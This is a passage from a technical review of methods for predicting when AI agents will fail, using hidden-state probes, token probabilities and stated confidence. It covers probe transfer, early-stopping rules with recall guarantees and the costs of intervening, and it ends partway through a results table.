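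A probe can also rank forecasts better than stated confidence does when the model has no special training in forecasting. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for stated confidence. The advantage persisted after Sarfati and colleagues removed runs in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the AUROCs were 0.768 and 0.669, but after a similar check the advantage was 0.055 and could have been due to chance.

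Much of what the forecasting probes detect may be about the question rather than the individual attempt. Probes applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. The forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the supplied articles contained the answer and 26% to 33% when they did not, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether the answer was there. Stated confidence also depended mainly on the prompt. When the researchers made a larger model from the same family answer without reasoning, it stated almost the same confidence as it did with reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

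Hidden states do not always give a better prediction. In Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. A probe on the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of at most 0.59. The probability the model gave to its chosen option reached 0.62 after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each option by a constant T before turning the scores z into probabilities:

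pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A value of T above 1 makes the model less confident. For GPT-4o, the best value was 4.1.

The same hidden states explained 58% of the variation in the model's temperature-scaled probabilities and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. In this experiment, a probe could therefore predict how confident the model would be much better than whether it would be right. The correlation between stated confidence and the scaled probabilities was only about 0.3 to 0.4 across four models.

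The result is a reason not to assume that hidden states always contain a strong signal of correctness, but it probably understates what a probe can do. The probe read a token before the model had written its answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself. It was also fitted on only a thousand questions, which is few for a probe with several thousand weights. The questions all came from one set of difficult factual questions, which gave the probe no clue as obvious as an answer in the supplied articles.

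### Probes and token probabilities on the same agent runs

The forecasting and trivia studies involve no tools. The most direct evidence on agents comes from Mammen and colleagues, who compared two methods based on hidden states with two based on token probabilities.

The simpler token method averages the probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote and recalibrates the result. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) introduced the stronger method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which measures how the probabilities change over the run. If they fall from 0.9 to 0.6 in one run and rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in another, the averages may be identical, but HTC can distinguish the runs. It uses 48 features, including values from the first and last steps and measures of stability, and a logistic regression turns them into a probability of success.

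Neither method uses the text that tools return, because the model assigns no probabilities to tokens it did not write. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to account for these responses by updating confidence at each step:

cₜ = δ·rₜ + (1 − δ)·cₜ₋₁·γ

Here rₜ is the confidence from the current step's token probabilities, cₜ₋₁ is the previous estimate and δ sets their relative weights. The factor γ is small when the last response was of a kind the agent did not expect. With δ = 0.4, rₜ = 0.9 and cₜ₋₁ = 0.8, the new confidence is 0.79 if γ is 0.9 but only 0.46 if γ is 0.2. Mao proposes testing the method on benchmarks for tool use.

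The first method that Mammen and colleagues base on hidden states is Latent Trajectory Dynamics. It measures how the hidden state moves between points such as the end of the reasoning, the end of the action and the feedback that follows. One of its 28 features is path efficiency, the distance between the first and last states divided by the total distance travelled:

efficiency = ‖h_T − h₁‖ / Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖

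If a hidden state had only two numbers and moved from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4), it would travel 7 units and end 5 units from its start, so its efficiency would be 5/7, or about 0.71. A state that returned to its starting point would have an efficiency of 0. The method therefore uses how the state moves and not what it represents at each point.

The other method, the Action Representation Probe, is closer to the probes described so far. It averages the last layer's hidden states from the end of each action, excluding the final submission. It then standardises this average and reduces it to 64 principal components, the combinations of numbers that vary most across runs. A logistic regression predicts success from these components.

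Three coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters attempted 200 command-line (Bash) tasks, 1,014 database (SQL) tasks and 971 Python tasks, with up to ten turns per run. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Tasks | Average token probability | HTC | Trajectory dynamics | Action probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen-14B | SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
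| Qwen-14B | Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen-7B | Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen-7B | SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen-7B | Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

The action probe had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine settings and averaged 0.76, compared with 0.70 for HTC. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, which had only about 45 successful runs, so the ranking there could easily be due to chance. Trajectory dynamics had the same average as HTC and did worse in four settings, so access to hidden states was not enough to beat token probabilities. The action probe's advantage came from what the states at the agent's actions represent, and the amount of movement between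 states added little by comparison.

The action probe's advantage is greater in ranking than in calibration. Its calibration error was lower than HTC's in only five settings, and the simple average of token probabilities had the lowest error of the four methods in four settings.

The action probe may also benefit from information that HTC never receives, because an agent's hidden states can reflect the error messages and query results it has read. A surface-feature scorer that counts error messages, like the one Ruan and colleagues used, might achieve some of the same gain, but Mammen and colleagues did not test one.

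Mammen and colleagues also did not ask their agents for a confidence estimate to use as a baseline. They argue that methods developed for single answers, including stated confidence, work poorly in long runs with tools. But stated confidence was the best measure that Li and colleagues tested at the end of a run, so this is a serious omission.

The action probe has also been tested only at the end of a run. Mammen and colleagues suggest using it during a run to stop an agent before it executes an action, but they trained and tested it on averages over whole runs. It might work much less well on a running average over the first few actions. Even at the end of a run, averaging may discard useful information. Li and colleagues cite an ALFWorld study in which stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 at the final step but only 0.783 when averaged over the run.

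Each model attempted each task once, always choosing the most probable token, so the AUROCs may mainly reflect the probe's ability to recognise hard tasks. Ruling this out would take repeated runs like those of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

### The missing three-way comparison

None of these studies compares stated confidence, token probabilities and a probe on the same agent runs. Li and colleagues did not train a probe, and Mammen and colleagues did not ask the agent to state its confidence. Sarfati and colleagues compared all three, but on maths problems where the model used no tools.

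Comparing AUROCs across the studies cannot establish which method predicts failure better. The 0.85 for stated confidence comes from models with at least 27 billion parameters answering research questions, while the action probe's average of 0.76 comes from much smaller models writing code. Hard tasks are probably also easier to recognise in one study than in the other.

Li and colleagues collected about 25,800 runs, eight by each of five models on 646 questions, which would allow a direct comparison of probes with stated confidence. All five models have public weights, so replaying even the smallest model's runs would recover the hidden states at the steps where the agent stated its confidence. To outperform stated confidence halfway through a run, a probe would need an AUROC of only slightly more than about 0.60. The repeated runs would also show whether any advantage remained when comparing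 attempts at the same question.

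## Transfer to new tasks, environments and models

A developer who has trained a failure probe for a shopping agent will want to keep using it when the shop adds products, the agent moves to another site, or a new version of the model comes out. Collecting and labelling hundreds of new runs each time would take far more work than fitting the probe. How much of the old probe is still usable depends on what has changed.

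### Resetting the threshold or relearning the weights

In the earlier example, the boots run that left out "hiking" had a failure score of 0.88, and the run that included it had 0.28. Suppose the agent moves to a shop with longer product pages, which raises the first number in every hidden state by 0.5. That number has a standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 1.2, so w·z + b rises by 1.2 for every run, and the two scores become 0.96 and 0.57. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag both runs, although their order, and therefore the AUROC, is unchanged.

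The developer can fix this without changing the weights by using some labelled runs from the new shop to choose a higher threshold. Another fix is to recompute the means used for standardising, which requires no labels. But if the new shop's tasks are also harder, part of the rise in scores reflects a higher chance of failure, and recomputing the means would hide it.

Neither fix helps if failure shows up in different components of the hidden state. The probe's weights are then wrong, and the developer has to retrain it. AUROC detects only this second problem. Nearly all the transfer results below are AUROCs, so they do not show whether an old threshold would still work. It may not, because a classifier can rank questions well and still give poor probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues' did when trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic.

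### New tasks in the same environment

Researchers usually split the data by task, so most published AUROCs already come from tasks outside the probe's training data. Ruan and colleagues point out that such a split still draws the training and test tasks from the same distribution, and they suggest holding out whole categories of task as the next test.

*Goal-Drift Probes* includes a somewhat harder test in ALFWorld. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.989 to between 0.88 and 0.91 on runs collected with new random seeds, and was 0.88 to 0.90 on about 970 runs from a separate set of ALFWorld tasks. The abstract describes the new collections as held out, so the researchers presumably did not retrain the probe. The drop of about 0.1 is notable because the model and environment were the same.

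### New types of error

A probe for tool calls will eventually encounter errors missing from its training data. To test how well a probe detects such errors, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* divides errors into two groups. One contains wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, and the other contains unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish one group from correct calls, then tested it on the other group and on new correct calls.

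The AUROC was above 0.75 in both directions for many of the models, while most models exceeded 0.80 when the probe had trained on every type. Transfer was about 0.05 to 0.1 better in the 70-billion-parameter models. None of the hidden-state transfer tests described here used larger models, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in much larger ones.

A second division, closer to what a developer might do, puts missing parameters, wrong types and syntax errors in one group, which a program can label automatically. The other group consists mainly of wrong values, which are harder to check. If a probe trained on the first group detects errors in the second, a developer could train it without anyone labelling wrong values by hand. The paper reports similar trends for this division.

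The programming language could explain much of this transfer. As noted earlier, a predictor that uses only the language would have an average AUROC of about 0.72 to 0.74. If both groups of errors are concentrated in Java and JavaScript to a similar degree, its AUROC would not fall when the type of error changes. An AUROC slightly above 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that the probe has learned what incorrect calls have in common. Language explains less of the advantage of the larger models, but that advantage is measured on few errors. Llama-3.3-70B made only 28 errors of the second kind in the first division, so an AUROC of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.1.

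### New types of task

*Goal-Drift Probes* also reports a mean AUROC of 0.99 for its ALFWorld probe on task types left out of training. The AUROC did not drop on these new task types, although it dropped by about 0.1 on new collections of runs. The held-out types probably came from the original collection, so they would share any features peculiar to it.

The task types are also quite similar. Heating an apple and cooling one take much the same steps: the agent finds the apple, carries it to an appliance, uses the appliance and puts the apple in its place. A run about to reach the step limit probably looks much the same in either case. The result shows that the probe does not depend on recognising a particular task type, but a probe that detects being stuck late in a run would transfer just as well as one that detects losing the objective.

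### A second coding benchmark

Silva and colleagues ran the most detailed test of probe transfer without retraining. They trained probes on SWE-bench Verified runs and tested them on SWE-bench Pro runs, and vice versa. The model and the software that ran the agent stayed the same. Pro is harder and includes more programming languages. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer, with the training benchmark first in each heading.

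| Property | Model | Pro → Pro | Verified → Pro | Verified → Verified | Pro → Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correctness | Laguna | 0.732 | 0.645 | 0.727 | 0.669 |
| Full correctness | Qwen3.6 | 0.832 | 0.767 | 0.828 | 0.781 |
| Partial correctness | Laguna | 0.722 | 0.648 | 0.708 | 0.615 |
| Partial correctness | Qwen3.6 | 0.841 | 0.776 | 0.808 | 0.771 |
| Regression | Laguna | 0.745 | 0.626 | 0.678 | 0.620 |
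| Regression | Qwen3.6 | 0.792 | 0.750 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Well-formedness | Laguna | 0.779 | 0.532 | 0.571 | 0.553 |
| Well-formedness | Qwen3.6 | 0.737 | 0.564 | 0.587 | 0.531 |

For full and partial correctness, a probe trained on the other benchmark scored 0.04 to 0.09 lower than one trained on the benchmark being tested. For full correctness, the transferred probe kept 62% to 86% of the advantage over guessing. Finding the best layer for the new benchmark requires labeled runs from it, but choosing the layer on the original benchmark would have lowered the correctness results by at most 0.005.

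A probe can also do better on a new benchmark than on the one it was trained on. The Qwen3.6 probe for regressions had an AUROC of 0.721 on Verified, where it was trained, and 0.750 on Pro. A probe trained on Pro reached 0.792, so retraining could still have helped.

Probes trained on Pro to predict well-formedness, meaning whether the code parses or compiles, did not transfer to Verified. This supports the earlier suspicion that they had mostly learned which programming languages tend to fail the check. Verified is mostly Python, so this helps little there. For Laguna, the first-layer probe's score fell from 0.760 on Pro to 0.484 on Verified. The comparison is inconclusive because Verified has few of these failures, and even probes trained on it detected little signal.

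Silva and colleagues interpret the transfer of the other three properties as further evidence that the agents represent the state of the program. But a probe that relies on a shortcut could also transfer. A probe that detects only whether the agent has made its first edit would work on either benchmark, and one that detects hard software problems might too.

### New environments

Ruan and colleagues tested their method in TextCraft, WebShop and ALFWorld, but they trained new probes and set new thresholds for each. They describe WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B as the strongest case of "transfer", by which they mean that the same procedure worked there. They state that they did not test a probe in a new environment without retraining it.

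Ruan and colleagues could test transfer between environments on their existing data. The same three models attempted TextCraft and WebShop, and each model's probes used the same layer in both, so a probe trained on TextCraft could score the existing WebShop runs. It may well predict failure much less accurately there, because the most informative step differed between the two environments and a missing crafting ingredient may not affect the hidden state in the same way as an unsuitable search result. Ruan and colleagues recommend updating the probe and its thresholds on labelled data when the distribution changes, and warn that a different layer may then work better.

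### Why a probe does not fit another model

A probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. Hidden states have 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, so a probe fitted to one model cannot score the other's hidden states. The Llama-3-8B result in *Goal-Drift Probes* must therefore come from a probe fitted to that model. The study of tool calls also trained separate probes for each of its models.

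Hidden states of equal size would not be enough for a probe to transfer between models. The two coding models that Silva and colleagues used, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, both have 40 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. A probe trained on Laguna would produce a score for Qwen3.6, but the 500th number in one model has no particular relation to the 500th in the other, because nothing makes separately trained models develop the same directions.

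Probes transfer more easily to a new version of the same model, because the new version starts from the old one's weights. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes that detected a safety property of prompts, not failure, and applied them unchanged from a base model to its distilled successors, which were trained on another model's outputs. The probes still worked, even though the direction that separated prompts with the property from those without it had rotated.

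A probe can still work after a moderate turn in the direction that separates failed runs from successful ones. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.90, its scores for both kinds of run follow bell curves of equal width, and the hidden states vary equally in every direction. If the separating direction turns by 30 degrees, the unchanged probe has an AUROC of 0.87. At 60 degrees it has 0.74, and at 90 degrees it has 0.50, which is chance. A developer who updates an agent's model could therefore try the old probe first, but would need labelled runs from the new version to check it.

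### Translating between models

For unrelated models, researchers can try to translate one model's hidden states into the other's. They run the same text through both and fit a linear map from the new model's states to the old model's:

h_old ≈ M·h_new + c

Here M is a table of weights and c is a list of constants. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) fits such maps on neutral text, without labels for the property the probe detects. Putting the translated state into the old probe gives

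w·h_old + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·h_new + (w·c + b)

so the new model gets a probe with the weights Mᵀw. Suppose the old weights are (1.2, −0.8), the new model has hidden states of three numbers, and the rows of M are (0.5, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, −1). The new weights are then (0.6, 0.8, 0.8). This works only to the extent that both models represent the property along directions that the map connects.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved a probe in this way from Pythia-70m to the larger Pythia-160m, where it was about as accurate as a probe trained on that model. Both models belong to the same family and are tiny by current standards. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) covers seven models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its map also learns which layers correspond, since models can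 differ in depth. The map transferred a probe for hallucinations (false statements by the model) better than simpler maps did on four datasets, and each translation took about 0.06 milliseconds.

Neither study tested agents, and failure may be harder to transfer than these properties because it depends on the model. If the old model often fails a task that the new one usually solves, even a perfectly translated probe could wrongly predict failure, because it was trained on the old model's failures. The labels therefore have to come from the new model's runs, though starting from a translated probe might reduce how many are needed.

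### Reading a second model

A third option is to train the probe on the hidden states of a second, open model, the observer, instead of the agent's. The developer feeds the text of the agent's run to the observer. When the agent's model changes, the observer and the dimensions of the probe stay the same. The method also works for agents with closed weights, provided the developer has a log of the run.

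Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe already works much like this, because it reads one model's hidden states while that model processes recorded agent runs. But the need for a tool is a simpler property than failure, and the probe still needs testing on new agents.

An observer model has access only to the text the agent read and wrote, so it cannot detect uncertainty in the agent's hidden states that never affects what the agent writes. The tasks that are hard for the observer may also differ from those that are hard for the agent. Running the observer requires extra computation at every step, whereas a probe on the agent uses states the agent has already computed. Comparing probes on the two models over the same runs would show how much the agent's hidden states improve failure prediction beyond its text alone.

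### Agents with closed weights

For closed models, a monitor can use the agent's visible behaviour. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on web agents based on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The researchers counted signs of trouble such as loops, repeated actions and errors, and queried the agent ten times at each step to measure how consistent its intentions and actions were. They then used logistic regression to predict whether the agent had already made a critical error that it would not correct, with labels assigned by another language model. With both kinds of feature, the AUROC on two benchmarks was 0.748 and 0.777 for Claude and 0.654 and 0.754 for GPT-5.2. An adapted version of HTC, the method based on token probabilities, scored 0.722 and 0.738 for GPT-5.2 but could not run on Claude, which does not supply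 those probabilities. The monitor transferred well to new kinds of website. When trained on four categories and tested on a fifth, it had an AUROC within 0.001 of that for a monitor trained on the same amount of data from the tested category. This may be because counts of loops and errors mean the same thing on a travel site as on a shopping site. The study did not include probes on hidden states, so it does not show which kind of monitor transfers better.

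### When transfer is only apparent

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) illustrates how a probe can seem to transfer without detecting failure itself. The study used OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced successful runs from 57 to 17 out of 100. Mahato and Ren then trained a probe on activations from a middle layer to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

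A probe trained to predict the outcome of whole runs could have scored well just by detecting the rectangle. Across the 200 runs, some with the rectangle and some without, a predictor given only whether it was present would have had an AUROC of 0.71. Mahato and Ren avoided this problem by comparing steps within failed runs that all had the rectangle, and their probe's AUROC was 0.972. When they shifted the camera image instead, the same probe scored 0.689 without refitting.

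This suggests that the probe had learned more than the appearance of the rectangle, but Mahato and Ren point out that it could be detecting poor image quality in general, or how far the task has progressed. Progress is especially easy to use, because the steps just before a failure come later in the run than the steps they are compared with. The high original score is also suspect, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. A simpler probe, which used only the difference between the average activations of failed and successful runs, fell from 0.654 to 0.635. Much of the fitted probe's advantage over the simpler one was therefore specific to the original setting.

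The threshold was a separate problem. Mahato and Ren set it so that 95% of the steps in undisturbed runs would score below it, yet the monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, because even a small share of false alarms adds up over many steps.

Task difficulty can also make a probe appear to transfer between text environments. If long lists of requirements make both shopping and household tasks hard, a probe that responds to such lists will rank runs well in both environments, even if it cannot tell failed runs from successful runs of the same task. Conversely, a probe may fail to detect difficulty in a new environment but keep a weaker signal about the individual run. The pooled AUROC would then fall sharply and would not show that the weaker signal transferred.

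The remedy is to measure a probe's within-task AUROC after transferring it to another benchmark. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this for probes trained and tested on the same benchmark. Silva and colleagues have up to ten runs per task on both Verified and Pro, so they could apply each probe to the other benchmark and compare its scores across runs of the same task. To rule out the first edit as a shortcut, they would compare only positions before that edit, or only positions after it, and label each position with the run's final outcome.

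## Stopping or correcting a run on the probe's warning

In the boots run, the probe gives a failure score of 0.88 after the first search. The system could then stop the run, start a new one, ask the shopper a question or try to correct the agent. The harm from a false alarm depends on which of these it does. Stopping a good run loses the purchase, restarting it wastes the steps already taken, a needless question takes up the shopper's time, and an unnecessary correction may cause errors in a run that was going well.

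A run with a high failure score can still be worth finishing. Suppose finishing a run costs 4 cents and a correct purchase is worth 50 cents. If the scores are well calibrated, the run is worth finishing whenever its chance of success is above 4/50, or 8%. The boots run has a 12% chance, so the system should let it continue.

Restarting makes sense only if a new run is likely to do better. The current run has seven of its eight steps left and a 12% chance of success, so continuing takes about 58 steps per expected success (7/0.12). If other runs of this task succeed half the time, restarting takes 16 steps per expected success (8/0.5). But if the probe's warning reflects only the difficulty of the task, a new run also has a 12% chance, and restarting is worse than continuing because it takes about 67 steps per expected success (8/0.12).

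Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts coding agents' unpromising runs. They report that it reduces token use by 14.6% to 20.4% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They trained it partly on pairs of failed and successful runs of the same task, and it gives no alarms during the first 20 steps.

### A threshold at every step

Ruan and colleagues' stopping rule does not need calibrated probabilities. The developer chooses a success recall, such as 90%, and the rule is designed to save as many tokens as possible while letting at least that share of the successful runs finish. After each of the first six steps, the system compares the probe's failure score with a threshold for that step and stops the run if the score is higher.

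The researchers set the thresholds using 20% of the tasks for calibration and another 20% to choose among combinations of thresholds. They test the finished rule on the remaining 60%.

Suppose the check after step 1 should let 95% of successful runs pass, and the calibration data contain 100 successful runs. A threshold that exactly 95 of them pass would be too optimistic, because the true pass rate could be as low as about 90%. Ruan and colleagues therefore use the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact lower limit based on the binomial distribution. If k of n successful runs pass, the limit is the pass rate p at which a result at least this good would have a probability of only 5%:

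Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = k to n

If 98 of the 100 successful runs pass, the limit is 93.8%, which is still below the required 95%. If 99 pass, the limit is 95.3%, so the threshold becomes the second-highest failure score among the 100 runs. With fewer than 59 successful runs, the limit stays below 95% even when all of them pass, so the check never stops a run.

A less cautious method takes the threshold directly from the ranking of the calibration scores. It saved more tokens in a test with a single check and a target of letting 95% of successful runs pass, but for two of the three models it let only 93.3% and 94.0% pass on average.

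### Combining the checks

A successful run has to pass every check, so the recall of the whole rule can be lower than that of any single check. Suppose each of two checks would let 98 of 100 successful runs pass. Then between 96 and 98 runs finish, depending on how many runs both checks would stop. With six such checks, between 88 and 98 finish. The pass rates of the individual checks do not determine the result, so Ruan and colleagues measure the recall of the whole rule directly.

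The researchers search over recall budgets, the pass rates required at each step. Each of the six checks can have a budget of 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% turns the check off. This gives 6⁶, or 46,656, combinations. For each one, they set the thresholds on the calibration runs and simulate the rule on separate runs reserved for choosing a combination. Among the combinations that reach the target recall plus a margin of two percentage points, they choose the one that saves the most tokens. If no combination qualifies, the rule stops no runs.

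The search can put the strict checks at the steps where the probe is informative. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe is weak after step 1 and strong after step 3, so the search can leave the first check off and allow most of the permitted losses later. But the strictest budgets were hardly usable. A 99% budget requires at least 299 successful runs, and the calibration data contain only about 160 runs per model and environment, so choosing 99% had the same effect as turning the check off.

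The margin is needed because the best of 46,656 combinations will have done well partly by luck. Ruan and colleagues tested this on TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, using 20 random divisions of the tasks. Without a margin, recall on the test runs fell below the target in 6 to 12 divisions, depending on the target. With the margin, recall fell below the target in at most four. The margin reduced the savings by about one percentage point at a 90% target and about ten at 95%.

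### Certifying a recall of 98%

A margin makes a shortfall less likely but doesn't guarantee the target recall. To get a guarantee, the developer fixes the rule and applies it to new runs not used to choose it. The Clopper–Pearson bound on these runs gives a lower limit for the recall of the whole rule, and the developer uses the rule only if this limit reaches the target.

The best possible result is that all n successful runs pass, and the limit is then 0.05^(1/n). To certify a recall of 98%, the developer needs

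n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

and therefore 149 successful runs. Certifying 99% takes 299, and 90% takes only 29. These numbers do not depend on how good the probe is. They also refer to successful runs only. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 ALFWorld runs, so collecting 149 successes at that rate would take about 670 runs.

In practice, a developer would want more than 149 good runs. A rule with a true recall of 99.5% has only about a 47% chance of letting all 149 pass, so the developer would reject it more often than not. If the rule stops one good run, certifying 98% recall takes 236 good runs in total.

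The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Eight runs of the same TextCraft task are likely to get similar scores, so 149 successes from 20 tasks contain less information than 149 successes from different tasks. The guarantee applies only if later runs resemble the certification runs. The savings that Ruan and colleagues report come from the version that uses the margin but not the certificate.

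### What the rule saves and what it costs

The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved at different recall targets, averaged over 20 divisions of the tasks. For comparison, the last column gives the best result with only one check.

| Environment | Model | 90% recall | 95% recall | 97% recall | One check, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2 | 45.0 | 31.6 | 40.1 |
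| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 22.0 |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 29.9 |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9 | 20.6 | 11.3 | 19.2 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7 | 13.6 | 12.0 | 2.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 8.3 |

The rule with the highest savings, 60.2%, also stops one in ten runs that would have succeeded. If an agent would have succeeded in 500 of 1,000 runs, the rule stops about 50 of them, and the success rate falls from 50% to 45%. At 97% recall, it stops only about 15 of them, but the savings in the same setting fall to 31.6%.

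Average recall was always within 2.4 percentage points of the target. The savings varied much more from one split of the tasks to another, with a standard deviation of 17 points for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop at 97% recall. A developer who calibrates the rule only once could therefore save far less than the average.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on what happens to the saved tokens. If the developer spends them on further tasks of the same kind, the number of successes per token changes by a factor of

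recall / (1 − share of tokens saved)

Stopping runs early changes the number of successes per token by a factor equal to the share of good runs kept divided by the share of tokens still used. For 90% recall and savings of 60.2%, this factor is 0.9/0.398, or about 2.3. It is above 1 whenever the share of tokens saved exceeds the share of good runs lost, as it does for the full rule in every row of the table. With a single check for Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the factor is about 0.93, so the developer would get fewer successes for the same number of tokens.

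This calculation assumes an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Ruan and colleagues did not use the saved tokens for retries or new tasks, and they note that doing so would need a separate test.

### Spending a fixed number of tokens

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded coding runs to test how many different tasks an agent could solve with a fixed number of tokens. A policy chooses a task, and the simulation draws one of that task's recorded runs at random. It then subtracts the run's tokens from the budget and uses the run's outcome as the result of the attempt. The policy can retry a task only until it is solved.

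The simplest policy, round-robin, gives every task a turn. Another ranks the tasks by a different model's success rate divided by their average cost, so cheap and easy tasks come first. A third, Thompson sampling, also learns from its own results. It describes each task's success rate by a beta distribution with the parameters

α = 1 + s and β = 1 + n − s

where s is the number of successes in n runs by the other model. A task that the other model solved nine times out of ten starts with an expected success rate of 10/12, or 83%, and one that it solved once starts with 2/12, or 17%. The policy draws a random value from each distribution, divides it by the task's cost and attempts the task with the highest result. After each attempt it updates the distribution.

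With Qwen3.6 and 2 million tokens, Thompson sampling solved 162.0 tasks on average, compared with 53.0 for round-robin. The fixed ranking solved slightly more, 166.6, and a policy that knew every task's true success rate solved 172.9.

The researchers then added a monitor, Automata, which uses the record of the agent's actions and could stop runs after step 5. They tuned its thresholds on half of the 500 tasks and tested it on the other half, with Laguna as the agent. When the monitor stopped runs but tasks were not chosen by difficulty, the agent solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than with Thompson sampling, depending on the token budget, and did no better than with round-robin. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, but these differences could be due to chance. The simulation counted only the tokens that a stopped run had used up to that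 point, which favours stopping.

Automata is a weak monitor at this stage, so the researchers also simulated monitors with a chosen within-task AUROC. Adding a simulated monitor to Thompson sampling solved more tasks only when the monitor's AUROC was at least about 0.84 with 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made most of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to about 0.90 to 1.00. Early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55, and the hidden-state probes on the same coding runs were no better on average.

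The requirement is probably higher with fewer tokens because the policy then attempts mostly easy tasks. Few of those runs fail, so stopping the failing ones saves little, and stopping a good run by mistake may lose a solved task. With more tokens, the policy reaches hard tasks, where most runs fail. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor did not help at 2 to 10 million tokens and began to help only at 25 million.

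Choosing tasks by difficulty requires information about difficulty before the policy starts. The policy did especially well here because mostly the same tasks were hard for both models (correlation 0.863). When the information came from a less similar collection of runs, Thompson sampling on SWE-rebench solved 46.1 tasks with 2 million tokens, fewer than the 52.5 it solved without prior information. The policies also used each task's average token use, supplied in advance, and confirmation of when a task was solved. Tests provide that confirmation on a coding benchmark, but the shopping agent would have to ask the user.

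### Why both results can hold

The earlier example of two Django tasks shows that a stopping rule can save many tokens without helping the agent solve more tasks. A rule that stops every run of django-10973, the harder task, at the start loses only one of the ten successful runs, so its recall is 90%. If all runs use the same number of tokens, the rule saves half of them. This would be a good result by the measures that Ruan and colleagues use, although the rule doesn't distinguish failing runs from successful runs of the same task.

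A developer who needs both tasks solved would gain little from this rule, because it would also stop every retry of django-10973. A policy based on each task's difficulty would attempt django-10914 first, then either move on or spend the remaining tokens on django-10973, which takes ten attempts on average. It would also save the tokens that the rule spends on the first steps of runs it then stops.

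The two studies also compare stopping with different alternatives. Ruan and colleagues compare their rule with other stopping rules and with letting every run finish, but not with choosing tasks by difficulty. A service that handles each request once can't postpone a hard request in favour of an easy one, so the savings from stopping may be worth the lost runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated the situation of a developer who has a fixed list of tasks and can retry.

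Differences in agents and tasks may also matter. Nobody has published the within-task AUROC of the probes in TextCraft and WebShop, so it could be much higher than that of monitors of coding agents. Ruan and colleagues could repeat the fixed-budget test on their recorded runs. If the agent solved more tasks under their rule than under a ranking by difficulty, the probe would be useful for more than identifying hard tasks.

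### When a warning does harm

A system can warn the agent and let it continue instead of stopping the run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that reads the text of a run and predicts whether it will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from the question sets HotPotQA and GAIA. Its AUROC was 0.936 on new tasks from these sets.

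When the critic predicted failure with a probability above 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways. In the rollback version, it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the other version, the action stood, but the agent received a message that the action might lead to failure and that it should reconsider. The system could intervene up to three times per run. The researchers tested each version with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, which gave four variants. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

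| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
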